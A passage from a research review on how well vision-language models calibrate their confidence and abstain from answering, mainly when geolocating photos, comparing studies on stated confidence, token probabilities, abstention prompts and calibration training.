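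A different prompt helped a little. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-VL-72B to describe the picture and rate its confidence in the description, then answer the question and rate its confidence in the answer. This reduced its ECE on the image problems from 0.431 to 0.365. Asking it to reconsider its confidence after answering reduced it less, to 0.402. Models can also be trained to be better calibrated, as in *VL-Calibration* (2026), but *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) finds that the trained model's confidence still depends little on its reasoning.

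All these models now have successors. The main comparison also measured how far stated confidence was from actual accuracy, not whether the models gave higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones.

### Stated numbers and token probabilities

Users don't normally see the probability a model assigns to each possible next token as it writes, but the average probability of the tokens it chose can also serve as an internal measure of confidence. This measure doesn't require asking the model how confident it is, so the model can't reply with a stock phrase such as "90%".

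*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, July 2026) compared the two measures in two small open models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM. The models had to identify the dish in each of 100 food photos from four options. They saw each photo undamaged and with six kinds of damage, including compression, blur, glare and darkness, at three levels each.

Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. On undamaged photos, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.49, compared with 0.92 for its token probabilities. The model got 99% of these photos right, so both figures depend on a single wrong answer and the gap between them isn't decisive. Ferdous calls the difference statistically robust in this condition and three others, two of which have the same problem.

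Conditions with more errors give better evidence of how well stated confidence tracks correctness. The table shows four conditions with between 7 and 13 wrong answers each, followed by severe darkness, where most answers were wrong.

| Damage | Right | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe glare | 87% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe loss of resolution | 92% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
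| Moderate darkness | 92% | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe motion blur | 93% | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Severe darkness | 22% | 0.68 | 0.62 |

In the first four conditions, where errors were rare, token probabilities were clearly better than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. Neither measure was much use in severe darkness, when the model was nearly always wrong. Accuracy fell by 77 percentage points compared with the undamaged photos, while stated confidence fell by about 3 points and token probability by about 6. A fact-checker with a badly underexposed photo therefore could not rely much on either measure.

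The two measures had nearly the same ECE on the undamaged photos, because a model that is nearly always right and always states a confidence of about 0.9 will look well calibrated. A correction fitted to undamaged photos lowered ECE in most conditions but raised it from 0.650 to 0.756 in severe darkness. A newsroom that learns to interpret a model's stated confidence on clear daytime photos may therefore misjudge it on a night scene.

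The study has other limits. Qwen2-VL's constant stated confidence of 0.9 may come partly from the prompt, since Ferdous used only one version of it in the full test. SmolVLM rarely stated a confidence, and its token probabilities were a weaker guide to errors. Both models are far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots, and choosing between four dishes is a much narrower task than naming a place.

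Token probabilities aren't always better calibrated than stated confidence. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B's token-based confidence was about 0.999 on 2,000 general questions about pictures, but it answered only 55.6% correctly. Short answers may partly explain this, because when a model strongly favours one word, a short answer has few other tokens to average over. Ferdous cites work on text models in which stated confidence was sometimes the better calibrated of the two.

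Calibration can also depend on whether the right answer is "yes" or "no". *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-8B yes-or-no questions about what two speakers in a dialogue had in common. When the model had one or both of the speakers' maps, the expected calibration error (ECE) of its token probabilities was at most 0.094 if the right answer was "yes" but at least 0.403 if it was "no". A model with the same tendency would have unreliable confidence in its answer to "Was this photo taken in Aleppo?" when the photo came from somewhere else.

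Averaging token probabilities can also overstate a model's confidence in a long answer about a location. Suppose a model gives the city a probability of 0.5, then writes four more tokens for a street in that city at 0.9 each. The average is 0.82, even though the model gave the city only an even chance. The later tokens depend on the city already written, so their high probabilities don't indicate whether the city is correct.

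Most chatbot users never see these probabilities. As a rough substitute, they can ask the same question several times in separate conversations, since different answers suggest the model is guessing. Matching answers are weaker evidence that the model is right, because a model that misinterprets a roadside post may do so every time.

### Doubt expressed in words

Most people don't ask a chatbot for a percentage, so they have to judge its confidence from words like "likely" and "appears to be". Two answers from Geo-R1 show that such words may reveal little.

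One photo shows a city junction at night, with a tower marked POSCO. Geo-R1 answered that the tower "looks like" the POSCO tower in Songdo, South Korea, and that the location was "likely" the business district there. Xu and colleagues present this as a success. A legible company name is strong evidence, so the model could have expressed more confidence.

The other photo shows a canal with boats and willows at Houhai Park in Beijing. Geo-R1 again began with "It looks like" and correctly named the Houhai lakes. But it then suggested the photo might show the area around Qianmen or Liulichang, two other parts of the city. The researchers count this as a failure and attribute it to too much deliberation. Both answers sound about equally unsure, so a reader couldn't tell from the wording which one to check. The researchers chose these examples, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens.

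Hedged answers are also hard to score. "Likely" might mean 60% or 90%, and an answer that names three places could count as right or wrong depending on which one the grader treats as the main claim. Researchers can still treat the wording as a confidence level by comparing how often hedged and unhedged answers are right.

The Tow Center's test of news excerpts from February 2025 allows part of that comparison. Assuming all 15 of ChatGPT's hedged answers were wrong, 64% of the other 185 were also wrong, compared with 67% of all its answers. Answers without a hedge were therefore hardly more trustworthy than its answers overall, at least in that version of ChatGPT.

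Hedging every answer is no more useful for spotting errors than hedging none. Hedging correct answers also makes checkers repeat work unnecessarily and teaches users to ignore the warnings.

### Photographers and source articles

There is almost no calibration data on photographers or source articles. IMAGEO-Bench and TimeSpot didn't ask who took a photo or where it first appeared. The Tow Center did ask about press photos in 2025, but its results contain too few correct answers to measure whether chatbots were more confident when they were right. The six chatbots other than GPT-5 gave only about three fully correct answers in total, so even a confidence percentage for every answer would not have made that test possible for them.

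Visual SimpleQA comes closest to testing this, since it asks for facts that a model can't read directly from a picture. But o3's low expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.085 may not apply to naming photographers, because a model can't work out their names from patterns. The benchmark's ECE also covers only the questions that a model tried to answer.

A useful test would ask for separate confidence figures for the place, date, photographer and publication, because a model could be well calibrated about the city but poorly about the photographer.

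## Does inviting the model to say "I don't know" help?

If a model's stated confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong, users can simply tell it not to answer unless it knows. This will usually reduce the number of wrong answers because the model answers less often, but the remaining answers aren't necessarily more reliable.

Suppose a model names a location for each of 100 photos and gets 40 wrong. When allowed to abstain, it withholds 30 of those answers, so its coverage is 70%.

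| | Answers given | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 100 | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| Withholds 30 at random | 70 | 42 | 28 | 40% |
| Withholds 30, of which 24 were wrong | 70 | 54 | 16 | 23% |

Withholding answers at random removes 12 errors, but each remaining answer is as likely to be wrong as before. The error rate falls only if the model withholds mostly wrong answers, so letting it say "I don't know" helps only to the extent that it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

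Abstention also withholds some right answers. In the last row, the user loses 6 right answers and avoids 24 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. Withholding the same number at random loses 18 right answers and avoids 12 wrong ones, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good. But in that case the original 40 wrong answers did more harm than the 60 right ones did good, and the user would do better not to ask the model at all.

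An editor about to print a caption should not let the model guess, but a reporter who wants leads to check on a map should, because a wrong guess may waste only a few minutes.

### A form with room for "unknown"

Most geolocation tests can't show how well models choose what to withhold, because they tell models to guess. Li and colleagues asked for a "best-guess" location in IMAGEO-Bench, and *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes prompting models for a "speculative guess" at the country, city, neighbourhood and exact location.

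For GeoContext, Zhang and Wang used two answer forms. In the permissive form, they allowed "unknown" for the area and the most specific place, and told the model to say so if it couldn't see something clearly. In the strict form, they told the model to commit to a name even when unsure. The share of answers that declined to name a building was 43.6% with the permissive form and 1.6% with the strict form.

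Zhang and Wang don't report how accurate the answers on the permissive form were, so it isn't clear which row of the table above those answers resemble. They do say that models answer more specifically when confident and are more confident on easier photos, which suggests that the models weren't withholding answers at random.

The strict form also didn't turn all those refusals into real building names. When models had a hint and had to name a building, researchers could match a name to a database entry in only 27.9% of answers. Some of the rest were real names missing from the database, but many weren't names at all and were in effect still refusals. Of 85 labels found in neither of two databases, 57 were descriptions or generic terms, such as "roadside public restroom".

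### A warning and a checklist

Zhang and Wang also tested two additions to the strict form. The first was a warning that the location mentioned by the user might be wrong, with an instruction to rely mainly on the picture. They compared 8,215 pairs of answers for the same photo, model and hint, one with the warning and one without. The table separates legible sites, which models could usually place without a hint, from illegible ones.

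| | Legible sites | Illegible sites |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the hint, without and with the warning | 18.7% → 12.6% | 29.4% → 21.0% |
| Within 1 km, without and with the warning | 55.2% → 59.2% | 22.6% → 23.0% |

Models followed the warning at both kinds of site, but it made them more accurate only at the legible ones. The small rise in accuracy at illegible sites could easily be chance. Models repeated the hint less often there, but the names they gave instead were no more accurate.

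At legible sites, the warning helped most when the hint was 3 to 6 km from the true spot, where accuracy rose from 48.2% to 54.2%. With hints less than 1.5 km away, accuracy rose only from 67.9% to 69.4%. Qwen3-VL-235B and Claude Opus 5 each gained more than 6 percentage points at legible sites, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gained less than half a point.

The warning also made answers slightly less specific. The share that the researchers could match to a building fell from 27.9% to 24.7%, because models more often named only a neighbourhood. This is a mild kind of abstention, although the form still banned "unknown". Zhang and Wang report no results for the warning combined with the permissive form. Those results would show whether models at illegible sites replace the hint with "unknown" instead of another wrong name.

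The second addition was a checklist. Before answering, the model had to describe the infrastructure, vegetation, architecture, script and terrain in the photo, and write "not visible" for anything it couldn't see. Three of the five models did this for photos from 18 sites. Accuracy didn't change at illegible sites and rose by 1.04 points at legible ones, which is within the range of chance. Models repeated the hint about as often as before.

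The models filled in the checklist, so the result can't be explained by their ignoring it. They wrote "not visible" in 7% of all fields and in 21% to 30% of vegetation fields, depending on the model. None wrote it for architecture. Zhang and Wang conclude that a checklist can only reorganise evidence that a model has already extracted from the photo, and that there is none at illegible sites.

This conclusion is plausible for illegible sites but less secure for legible ones. The checklist required models to report only the script of any visible text, not its content, and then base their answer on the list. A model that followed these instructions closely would have ignored a street name it could read. Since models are much less accurate when researchers hide the text in street scenes, this rule may have cancelled out some of the checklist's benefit.

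### Permission is weaker than pressure

The warning and the checklist were meant to improve answers, not to make the model abstain. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, April 2026) tested abstention directly. It took answerable questions and spoiled the evidence for about half of them, for example by masking part of a picture, blurring it or adding a contradiction. Its benchmark, MM-AQA, has 553 college-level science questions with images and 1,526 questions about long documents.

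Models could abstain under the plain instructions but weren't encouraged to. The strong instructions stated consequences for wrong answers. The table shows the results for each, plain first.

| Model and questions | Abstained when there was no answer | Right when there was one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, science | 1.2% → 41.7% | 60.7% → 59.7% |
| GPT-5, science | 4.9% → 37.2% | 68.3% → 61.8% |
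| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, science | 4.0% → 18.2% | 50.0% → 47.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, documents | 17.0% → 71.2% | 67.3% → 64.6% |
| GPT-5, documents | 2.0% → 53.5% | 62.9% → 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, documents | 3.6% → 37.9% | 58.2% → 59.8% |

Merely allowing the model to say "I don't know" had very little effect, but pressing it to do so had a large effect and lost few right answers. The published rates imply that under the strong instructions Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on about 119 science questions, of which about 105 had no answer, so it abstained far more selectively than chance. But the share of its answers that were wrong fell only from about 67% to 59%, because it still answered most of the questions that had no answer.

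GeoContext's permissive prompt drew far more refusals than plain permission did in MM-AQA. The models and questions differ, but the form of the invitation may matter too. GeoContext let a model answer "unknown" for individual fields, so it could decline to name the building and still name the city, whereas abstaining in MM-AQA meant giving up the whole answer.

Madhusudhan and colleagues also tried other ways to get models to abstain, including asking for a confidence rating from 1 to 5 and treating any answer rated 3 or lower as withheld. Under the plain instructions, this raised GPT-5's abstention rate on questions without an answer to 39.0% for science and 58.6% for documents, slightly higher than with the strong instructions. GPT-5 lost few right answers as a result. However, the researchers chose the cut-off using the same questions, so it may work less well on new ones.

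They also told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reason about whether the evidence was available before answering. It then abstained on 62.8% of the science questions that had no answer and got 64.3% of the others right, more than under the plain instructions. On the document questions, abstention rose to 82.8%, but right answers fell from 67.3% to 46.4%. Unlike GeoContext's checklist, this prompt made the model judge whether the evidence was sufficient and let it stop if it wasn't.

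Having a model check the answers led to many more refusals. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the science questions and then reviewed its answers in a separate step, it abstained on 82.9% of the unanswerable questions. But it got only 38.2% of the answerable ones right, down from 60.7%. More rounds of checking didn't help.

Repeating the question did worse. The researchers asked Claude each question ten times and counted it as abstaining if no answer got a majority. On the science questions, this caught only 17.3% of those that had no answer and reduced right answers to 49.0%. Asking repeatedly may still expose some guesses about a photo, but it is a poor automatic rule for deciding when to abstain.

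### The gaps that models notice

How often Claude abstained depended on how the researchers made a question unanswerable. With strong instructions and step-by-step reasoning, it abstained on 78.5% of science questions reworded to ask for something unavailable, such as an object that wasn't in the picture. It abstained on only 26.2% when the researchers kept the wording but masked or cropped out part of the picture. For documents, it detected removed evidence 86.4% of the time and contradictory evidence 37.6%.

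Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that models abstain when a question is obviously broken, but try to recover an answer when some evidence remains. "Where was this taken?" is never a broken question, and a photo of an ordinary façade looks complete even if it could have been taken on many streets. Results for photo geolocation may therefore be closer to the 26.2% than to the 78.5%, though MM-AQA didn't test it.

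Prompting may also not be the best way to get a model to abstain. *Dr. No* (2026) describes changing the internal features of LLaVA 1.6, an older open model, while it answers. On unanswerable questions about images, this worked better than a prompt inviting the model to abstain.

Abstention rates also depend on how researchers count hedged answers. *TRAPSBench* (2026), a benchmark of physics questions about videos, instructs its automatic judge to count a hedged reply as an answer if it still commits to one. By this rule, "I'm not sure, but it looks like Lisbon" is an answer. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) has a stricter standard for refusals, which must also name the missing visual evidence. For a photo, that might be "no sign is legible", so the user would also know what to include in another photo.

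### Longer reasoning can lead to fewer refusals

The amount of reasoning affects how often a model abstains, even when the prompt stays the same. *FlagEval Findings Report* tested models on 39 text questions about obscure facts, and the table shows the results. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Model and setting | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Error rate among answers given |
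|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, minimal effort | 59.6% | 35.3% | 5.1% | 37% |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 60.3% | 7.1% | 32.7% | 11% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 64.1% | 14.7% | 21.2% | 19% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 64.7% | 26.3% | 9.0% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no thinking | 71.8% | 20.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 68.6% | 16.7% | 14.7% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.4% | 18.6% | 0% | 19% |
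| o3 | 85.9% | 14.1% | 0% | 14% |

At low reasoning effort, GPT-5-mini left about a third of the questions unanswered and made few errors. At high effort, it answered nearly all of them, but right answers rose by 4.4 percentage points while wrong ones rose by 19.2. About four in five of the additional answers were therefore wrong, as in the 24-of-30 example, so the low setting had mostly withheld wrong answers.

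Claude Sonnet 4 showed the opposite pattern, abstaining about twice as often when thinking was on. In cases where it abstained only with thinking on, it usually began its reasoning by noting that the question might need a search and that it should be careful. In other cases, it recognised that a search might be needed and still gave a firm answer. The differences for Claude are also small, and each model gave only about 156 answers over four runs.

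More reasoning therefore doesn't consistently change how often a model abstains, and greater knowledge doesn't make it more likely to abstain. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 never declined to answer, and neither did Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which got about 90% right in a single later run. A user who wants few errors would do better with o3 than with a weaker model that abstains often, unless that model is as selective as GPT-5-mini was at low effort. These were text questions, so the rates may not apply to photos.

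### Rating the picture before the answer

If a user wants to discard answers below a certain confidence, the confidence figures have to reflect how likely the answers are to be correct. Xuan and colleagues designed their two-stage prompt to improve these figures. The model rates its description of the picture before it rates its answer. The idea is that a low rating for the description will lead the model to give lower confidence to an answer based on it.

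The researchers tested the prompt on mathematics, game, science and algorithm problems shown as images. The prompt lowered the expected calibration error of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 0.467 to 0.424, a smaller improvement than the 72B model's. Accuracy rose from 53.7% to 57.0% for the 72B model and from 47.7% to 49.2% for the 7B model.

Part of the improvement in calibration therefore came from more accurate answers rather than lower stated confidence. If the 72B model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence fell only from about 97% to 94%, while 43% of its answers were still wrong. With averages this high, few answers would fall below a cut-off such as 70%. Results were worst on game problems, where accuracy was 26.0% and calibration error was 0.664 even with the two-stage prompt.

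Another prompt had the model give several candidate answers with a confidence for each, and the answer with the highest confidence was kept. This raised the 72B model's calibration error slightly, from 0.431 to 0.447. None of these tests measured how many errors a user would avoid by discarding low-confidence answers, and none used photo locations.

### Naming only the country

A model that can't identify the street can give just the country instead of guessing or saying nothing. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had named only countries on IMAGEO-Bench's street scenes, about 8 answers in 100 would have been wrong instead of 56, but the user would have lost 44 correct cities. Ideally, it would name the city for those 44 photos and only the country for the rest, but that again requires a way to tell which of its city answers are right.

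GeoCLIP, a dedicated geolocation model, shows a similar gap. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that it placed 36.6% of the photos in DoxBench within 25 km of their true location, 90.2% within 200 km and 98.5% within 750 km. Researchers often call accuracy within 750 km country-level, but that distance can cross several borders in Europe, so an answer that puts a Czech road in Germany could easily count as correct.

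Countries can also be hard to tell apart. *GeoSEAN* (2026) describes an image classifier that only has to choose between 11 Southeast Asian countries, and it is still wrong for about one photo in seven. The annotation guidelines in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) treat an answer as a hallucination if it is more specific than the image allows. Their example is "a beach in Thailand" for a generic tropical beach. For such a photo, the honest answer is a region that spans several countries or a list of countries.

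Whether naming only the country is useful also depends on the question. A correct country would settle a dispute over whether a photo shows Gaza or Yemen, but it wouldn't help someone looking for a particular building. Limiting answers to the country also wouldn't have prevented Grok's false answers about the Gaza photos, because Grok got the country wrong.

*Not Where You Think* (2026) gives a prompt that asks a model to choose its own level of detail and ties confidence to that level. A legible shop sign or an unmistakable landmark justifies a confidence of at least 0.90, while a guess that is reliable only for the country should get 0.20 to 0.44. The prompt asks for "the highest level honestly justified", but it also requires a city plus a street, landmark or other distinctive feature, and warns against vague descriptions such as "coastal town in Portugal". A model that recognises only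 a coastal town in Portugal can't follow both instructions.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, measured how a prompt changes the level of location detail in a model's answer. Because they wanted to protect privacy, they used photos that people had labelled by how much the answer should reveal: a continent or region at most, the country or city, or the exact place. Answers about a private home were meant to give less detail than answers about a public landmark, even when the evidence was clear.

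The researchers gave four small open models a written privacy policy to follow. With the policy, the share of Llama 3.2 11B's answers that revealed too much fell from 40.7% to 23.9%, but the share that revealed too little rose from 20.6% to 40.7%. The share at the right level fell slightly, from 38.7% to 35.4%. Two other models also moved towards too little detail, though one of them matched the labels more often overall. The fourth hardly changed. So the policy mainly made Llama reveal less in general. A prompt asking for no more detail than the evidence supports could have the same effect, but this study can't show whether it would.

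### Photographers and source articles

None of these experiments included questions about who took a photo. The closest evidence comes from the Tow Center's tests of chatbots, which recorded refusals but didn't compare prompts with and without an invitation to abstain. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, in an early test on quotations from news articles, only seven of ChatGPT's outputs used words such as "appears" or "might" or said that it couldn't find the article.

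In the larger test of eight search tools, a refusal didn't reliably indicate that the tool couldn't reach the source. ChatGPT and both versions of Perplexity sometimes declined questions about publishers that allowed their crawlers, and sometimes correctly identified articles from publishers that blocked them. The Columbia Journalism Review found that Perplexity Pro identified nearly a third of the 90 excerpts it should not have been able to access.

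Deciding when to abstain should be simpler when a model is asked who took a photo than when it is asked where the photo was taken. The model should always decline to name a photographer if the photo carries no credit, it has no matching page, and it doesn't recognise the picture from training. Researchers could test this easily with unpublished photos, because any name a model gave would be a fabrication or a lucky guess. They would also need published photos with known credits, since a model that always declined would get a perfect score on the unpublished ones.

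## Can training or retrieved evidence reduce invented answers?

Training might improve a model's judgement, and a search tool or news archive might supply evidence that the photo lacks. A prompt can't do either. Training and retrieval have both made answers more accurate in studies, but the main results don't show whether models invented fewer clues, checks or sources.

### Separate scores for seeing and reasoning

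A model that places a Czech road in Germany may have misread the roadside post, or read it correctly and drawn the wrong conclusion. A single confidence figure can't show which error occurred. *VL-Calibration*, a method that researchers at Zhejiang University presented at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, trains models to give two figures instead.

The trained model describes the picture, reasons about it and answers. It then gives two scores from 0 to 10, one for the description and one for the reasoning. The researchers rescale both to between 0 and 1 and combine them:

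overall confidence = 2 × visual × reasoning / (visual + reasoning)

The overall confidence is always closer to the lower score, so a confident deduction from a doubtful clue still gets a low figure. If a model scores its reasoning at 0.9 but its description at 0.3, the overall confidence is 0.45, while an ordinary average would be 0.6.

The training reward has three parts:

- Accuracy: 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
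- Calibration: a penalty of 2 × (overall confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- Visual certainty: a penalty of 0.4 × (visual confidence − estimated visual certainty)².

The table adds up the accuracy and calibration parts.

| Overall confidence | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.98 | −1.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.2 | −0.28 | −0.08 |

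On average, a model scores best by stating its actual chance of being right. If that chance is p, these two parts average 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below 50%. Replying "I don't know" with zero confidence would earn 0, so this formula, unlike scoring rules that make guessing worthwhile, favours declining when an answer is more likely wrong than right. But a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would also earn 0, so the formula doesn't specifically reward refusal. The paper reports no refusal rate.

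Nobody had labelled the descriptions as right or wrong, so the visual part of the reward relies on an estimate. The researchers hid 80% of the image and measured how much this changed the model's probabilities for the words it had written. If the probabilities hardly change, the description probably comes from what such pictures usually show. The estimate also includes the model's confidence in each word. A German road sign added only because such signs are common should get a low estimate, so this part of the reward comes close to targeting invented clues.

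The estimate is rough, though. Across 1,500 descriptions, it ranked a correct one above an incorrect one about 75% of the time, as judged by Gemini 3 Pro, whose judgements may contain errors.

### Results on thirteen benchmarks

The table shows averages for two sizes of the open model Qwen3-VL. RLCR is an earlier training method with a single confidence score. Higher AUROC and lower expected calibration error (ECE) are better.

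| Model | Right | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 51.6% | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| 4B, RLCR | 70.4% | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| 4B, VL-Calibration | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |
| 8B, before training | 61.0% | 0.553 | 0.401 |
| 8B, RLCR | 73.1% | 0.670 | 0.171 |
| 8B, VL-Calibration | 76.1% | 0.764 | 0.071 |

(The paper's text gives the untrained 8B model an ECE of 0.204, but its table gives 0.401.)

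Most of the gain in accuracy also came from RLCR, so it doesn't depend on having two scores. Splitting the score barely changed calibration by itself, with the 4B model's ECE at 0.164 for two scores and 0.167 for one. Calibration improved only when training also rewarded the model for matching its visual score to the estimate.

The thirteen benchmarks mainly cover mathematics and diagrams, and none tests geolocation. The closest is A-OKVQA, which asks general-knowledge questions about everyday photos. The 4B model was already well calibrated on A-OKVQA, and training only reduced its ECE from 0.022 to 0.017. Its AUROC, however, rose from 0.584 to 0.695.

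A more relevant test used mathematics problems with their pictures removed. Training lowered the 4B model's average confidence on these from 0.70 to 0.22, compared with a drop from 0.93 to 0.83 when the pictures were included. A trained chatbot might therefore express more doubt about a video it never received, such as the one of the Glasgow fire. An ambiguous façade is a harder case, because the model has a picture and must detect that it isn't enough.

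The researchers also sorted confident errors by cause, using 1,000 answers. The most common cause was visual hallucination, in which the model described something absent from the picture or misread something in it. Other errors came from faulty logic or from relying on what is usually true instead of on the picture. The paper's text gives no percentages. The researchers counted any confidence above 0.40 as high, which is a low bar, and they didn't report whether training made false descriptions rarer.

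### Does the confidence depend on the reasoning?

*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, published in September 2026, tests whether a model's confidence responds to the reasoning it has just written. Researchers at Chung-Ang University in South Korea took the same Qwen3-VL models before and after VL-Calibration training, altered their written reasoning, and measured how their confidence changed.

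In one experiment, researchers swapped the description, the reasoning or the answer for an alternative. They compared the probabilities the model gave to each confidence score using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. They treated anything up to 0.1 as practically no change. Swapping the description left the 4B model's confidence practically unchanged in about 40% of comparisons before training and 82–90% after. For swapped answers, the figure rose from 58–72% to 78–89%.

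The result for descriptions is weaker than it looks, because the instructions required every alternative description to describe the picture accurately. A careful person would be equally confident after reading two accurate descriptions of the same scene. Swapped answers are a better test, since two different answers usually can't both be right.

The researchers also added errors to 18,295 test items by changing one observation, such as a number or a colour, putting one mistake in the reasoning, or changing the answer. In a separate experiment, they let the model see the answer but none of the reasoning while it wrote its confidence. The table shows how far average confidence fell, in percentage points.

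| | 4B, before → after training | 8B, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| One error added | 5.9 → 5.3 | 8.4 → 6.5 |
| All reasoning hidden | 4.3 → −1.2 | 7.9 → −1.8 |

Even before training, an added error lowered confidence by only a few points, and errors in the description had the least effect. After training, hiding the reasoning made almost no difference on average (the negative figures mean that confidence rose slightly). This average could conceal larger changes in both directions, because confidence should rise when bad reasoning that the model had detected is hidden, and fall when good reasoning is hidden.

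The added errors are therefore the best evidence that confidence depends little on the reasoning. Some of them were subtle, as another model identified the flawed version in only about three quarters of the pairs sampled. On the main benchmarks, the evidence that training made the problem worse is modest, especially for the 4B model, whose change is within the margin of error. The evidence is much stronger on GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, where an added error lowered the 8B model's confidence by 14.5 points before training and only 1.1 points after it. But in the comparison of other methods in the paper's appendix, calibration training weakened the disconnect between confidence and reasoning.

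The better calibration didn't fully carry over to general questions about pictures, either. On GQA and the similar MM-Vet set, training raised the 4B model's ECE and lowered the 8B model's. AUROC hardly changed for either model, so their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only about as well as before.

One explanation is that the trained model has learned how often it gets each kind of question right. Its estimate of that rate could help a newsroom decide which photos to check first. It would be little help in spotting an invented road sign, because adding a false detail to the description barely lowers the estimate.

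### More reasoning for harder photos

Models could also learn to treat hard photos differently. *Locatability-Guided Adaptive Reasoning for Image Geo-Localization with Vision-Language Models* (March 2026) describes Geo-ADAPT, a version of Qwen3-VL-8B that learns which photos need longer reasoning.

The method scores each training photo by how distinctive its visible features are, then adjusts the score using two older systems. One of these, GRE, reasons from clues, while the other, GeoRanker, compares the photo with a database. The adjustment multiplies the score by

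0.4 + 0.6 × e^(−0.01d) × e^(−0.01g)

where d is GRE's error in kilometres and g is how much larger that error is than GeoRanker's, or 0 if it isn't larger. If GRE misses by 100 km and GeoRanker by 20 km, the multiplier is about 0.5.

The model learns to reason longer on photos where GRE's error was more than 50 km larger than GeoRanker's. But if both systems miss a photo by 1,000 km, the rule assigns it standard reasoning because their errors are equal. So photos that neither system can place don't necessarily get longer reasoning, let alone a refusal.

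Geo-ADAPT's prompt allows the model to abstain by writing "Unknown" for the country, city and coordinates when there aren't enough clues, but also tells it to name the most probable place when several seem equally likely. A wrong country and "Unknown" both earn zero reward, so a wrong guess scores no worse than abstaining. The paper doesn't report how often the model abstained.

Another reward does target invented clues. It is higher when an object detector finds the things that the model mentions and when a reference answer mentions them too. The paper states that Geo-ADAPT substantially reduces hallucinations, but the researchers measured accuracy and did not count invented clues. On their own test, the model named the right city for 55.8% of photos, compared with 54.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without the reward for visible clues, the figure was 53.9%.

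One of the paper's successful examples shows why accuracy isn't a good substitute. The photo shows a small American shopping centre with branches of Cold Stone Creamery and Paris Baguette. Geo-ADAPT read the number 17510 on the building and named a shopping centre and street address in Tampa, Florida. The paper credits it with finding the exact centre, but the model's coordinates are about 42 km from the recorded ones. Unless the record is wrong, the photo shows a different place. Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised the same chains, named the United States and answered "Unknown" for the city, which the paper treats as a failure.

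### Searching with part of the photo

Search tools can supply evidence, but a model also has to recognise which results are relevant. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *REVERSE*, trained Qwen3-VL-4B to do this in May 2026. The model works in a loop and can use one tool at a time:

1. It looks for informative details and can zoom in on part of the photo.
2. It chooses a region, and the software runs a reverse image search on it with Google Lens.
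3. It lists which of the results match the photo. The list can be empty.
4. It uses the accepted results to search the web in words, revises its guess, and either continues or gives a country, a city and coordinates.

In one example, the photo showed a round stone astronomical instrument. The image search returned ten pages, and the model accepted five, which identified an observatory in Jaipur, India. The model then searched for the observatory's coordinates and gave a location within 3.4 km of the recorded one.

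Before this training, the same model could reject good evidence. For a photo of a sculpture in New York's Zuccotti Park, the search results clearly named the park, but the model rejected them because the buildings looked like Chicago. It then ran another search on a cropped region of the photo and answered Chicago. After training, it accepted the first result and answered New York.

The researchers trained the model on 4 million photos with coordinates, then on 4,427 examples of tool use by a larger model, Kimi K2.6, and finally by reinforcement learning. Part of the reward depends on how well the model separates relevant search results from irrelevant ones, measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. If four of ten results are relevant and the model accepts three of those and one irrelevant result, it scores (3 × 5 − 1 × 1) / √(4 × 4 × 6 × 6), or about 0.58.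 It would score 0 for accepting all ten, so it can't earn this reward by accepting every result.

The table shows results on Im2GPS3k, a standard set of 2,997 photos. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Version of the model | Within 25 km | Within 750 km | No valid answer | Answered, but over 750 km off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no tools | 32.3% | 62.6% | 28.7% | 8.7% |
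| Untrained, with tools | 36.0% | 60.9% | 17.0% | 22.1% |
| Trained on coordinates, no tools | 42.5% | 74.8% | 0% | 25.2% |
| Full REVERSE training, with tools | 48.3% | 73.5% | 0.9% | 25.6% |

The full training greatly improved accuracy, but it also nearly tripled the number of answers that were more than 750 km off. The untrained model often failed to give valid coordinates, probably on harder photos, while the trained one almost always answered. A user would have received fewer badly wrong locations from the untrained model, though its failures weren't necessarily deliberate refusals.

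The prompt explains some of this. If the tools fail or find nothing, the model must give its best answer from the photo alone and can't leave the coordinates blank. The model can therefore reject every search result and still name a city. The paper doesn't report how often this happened, or how often the model cited something its search results didn't support.

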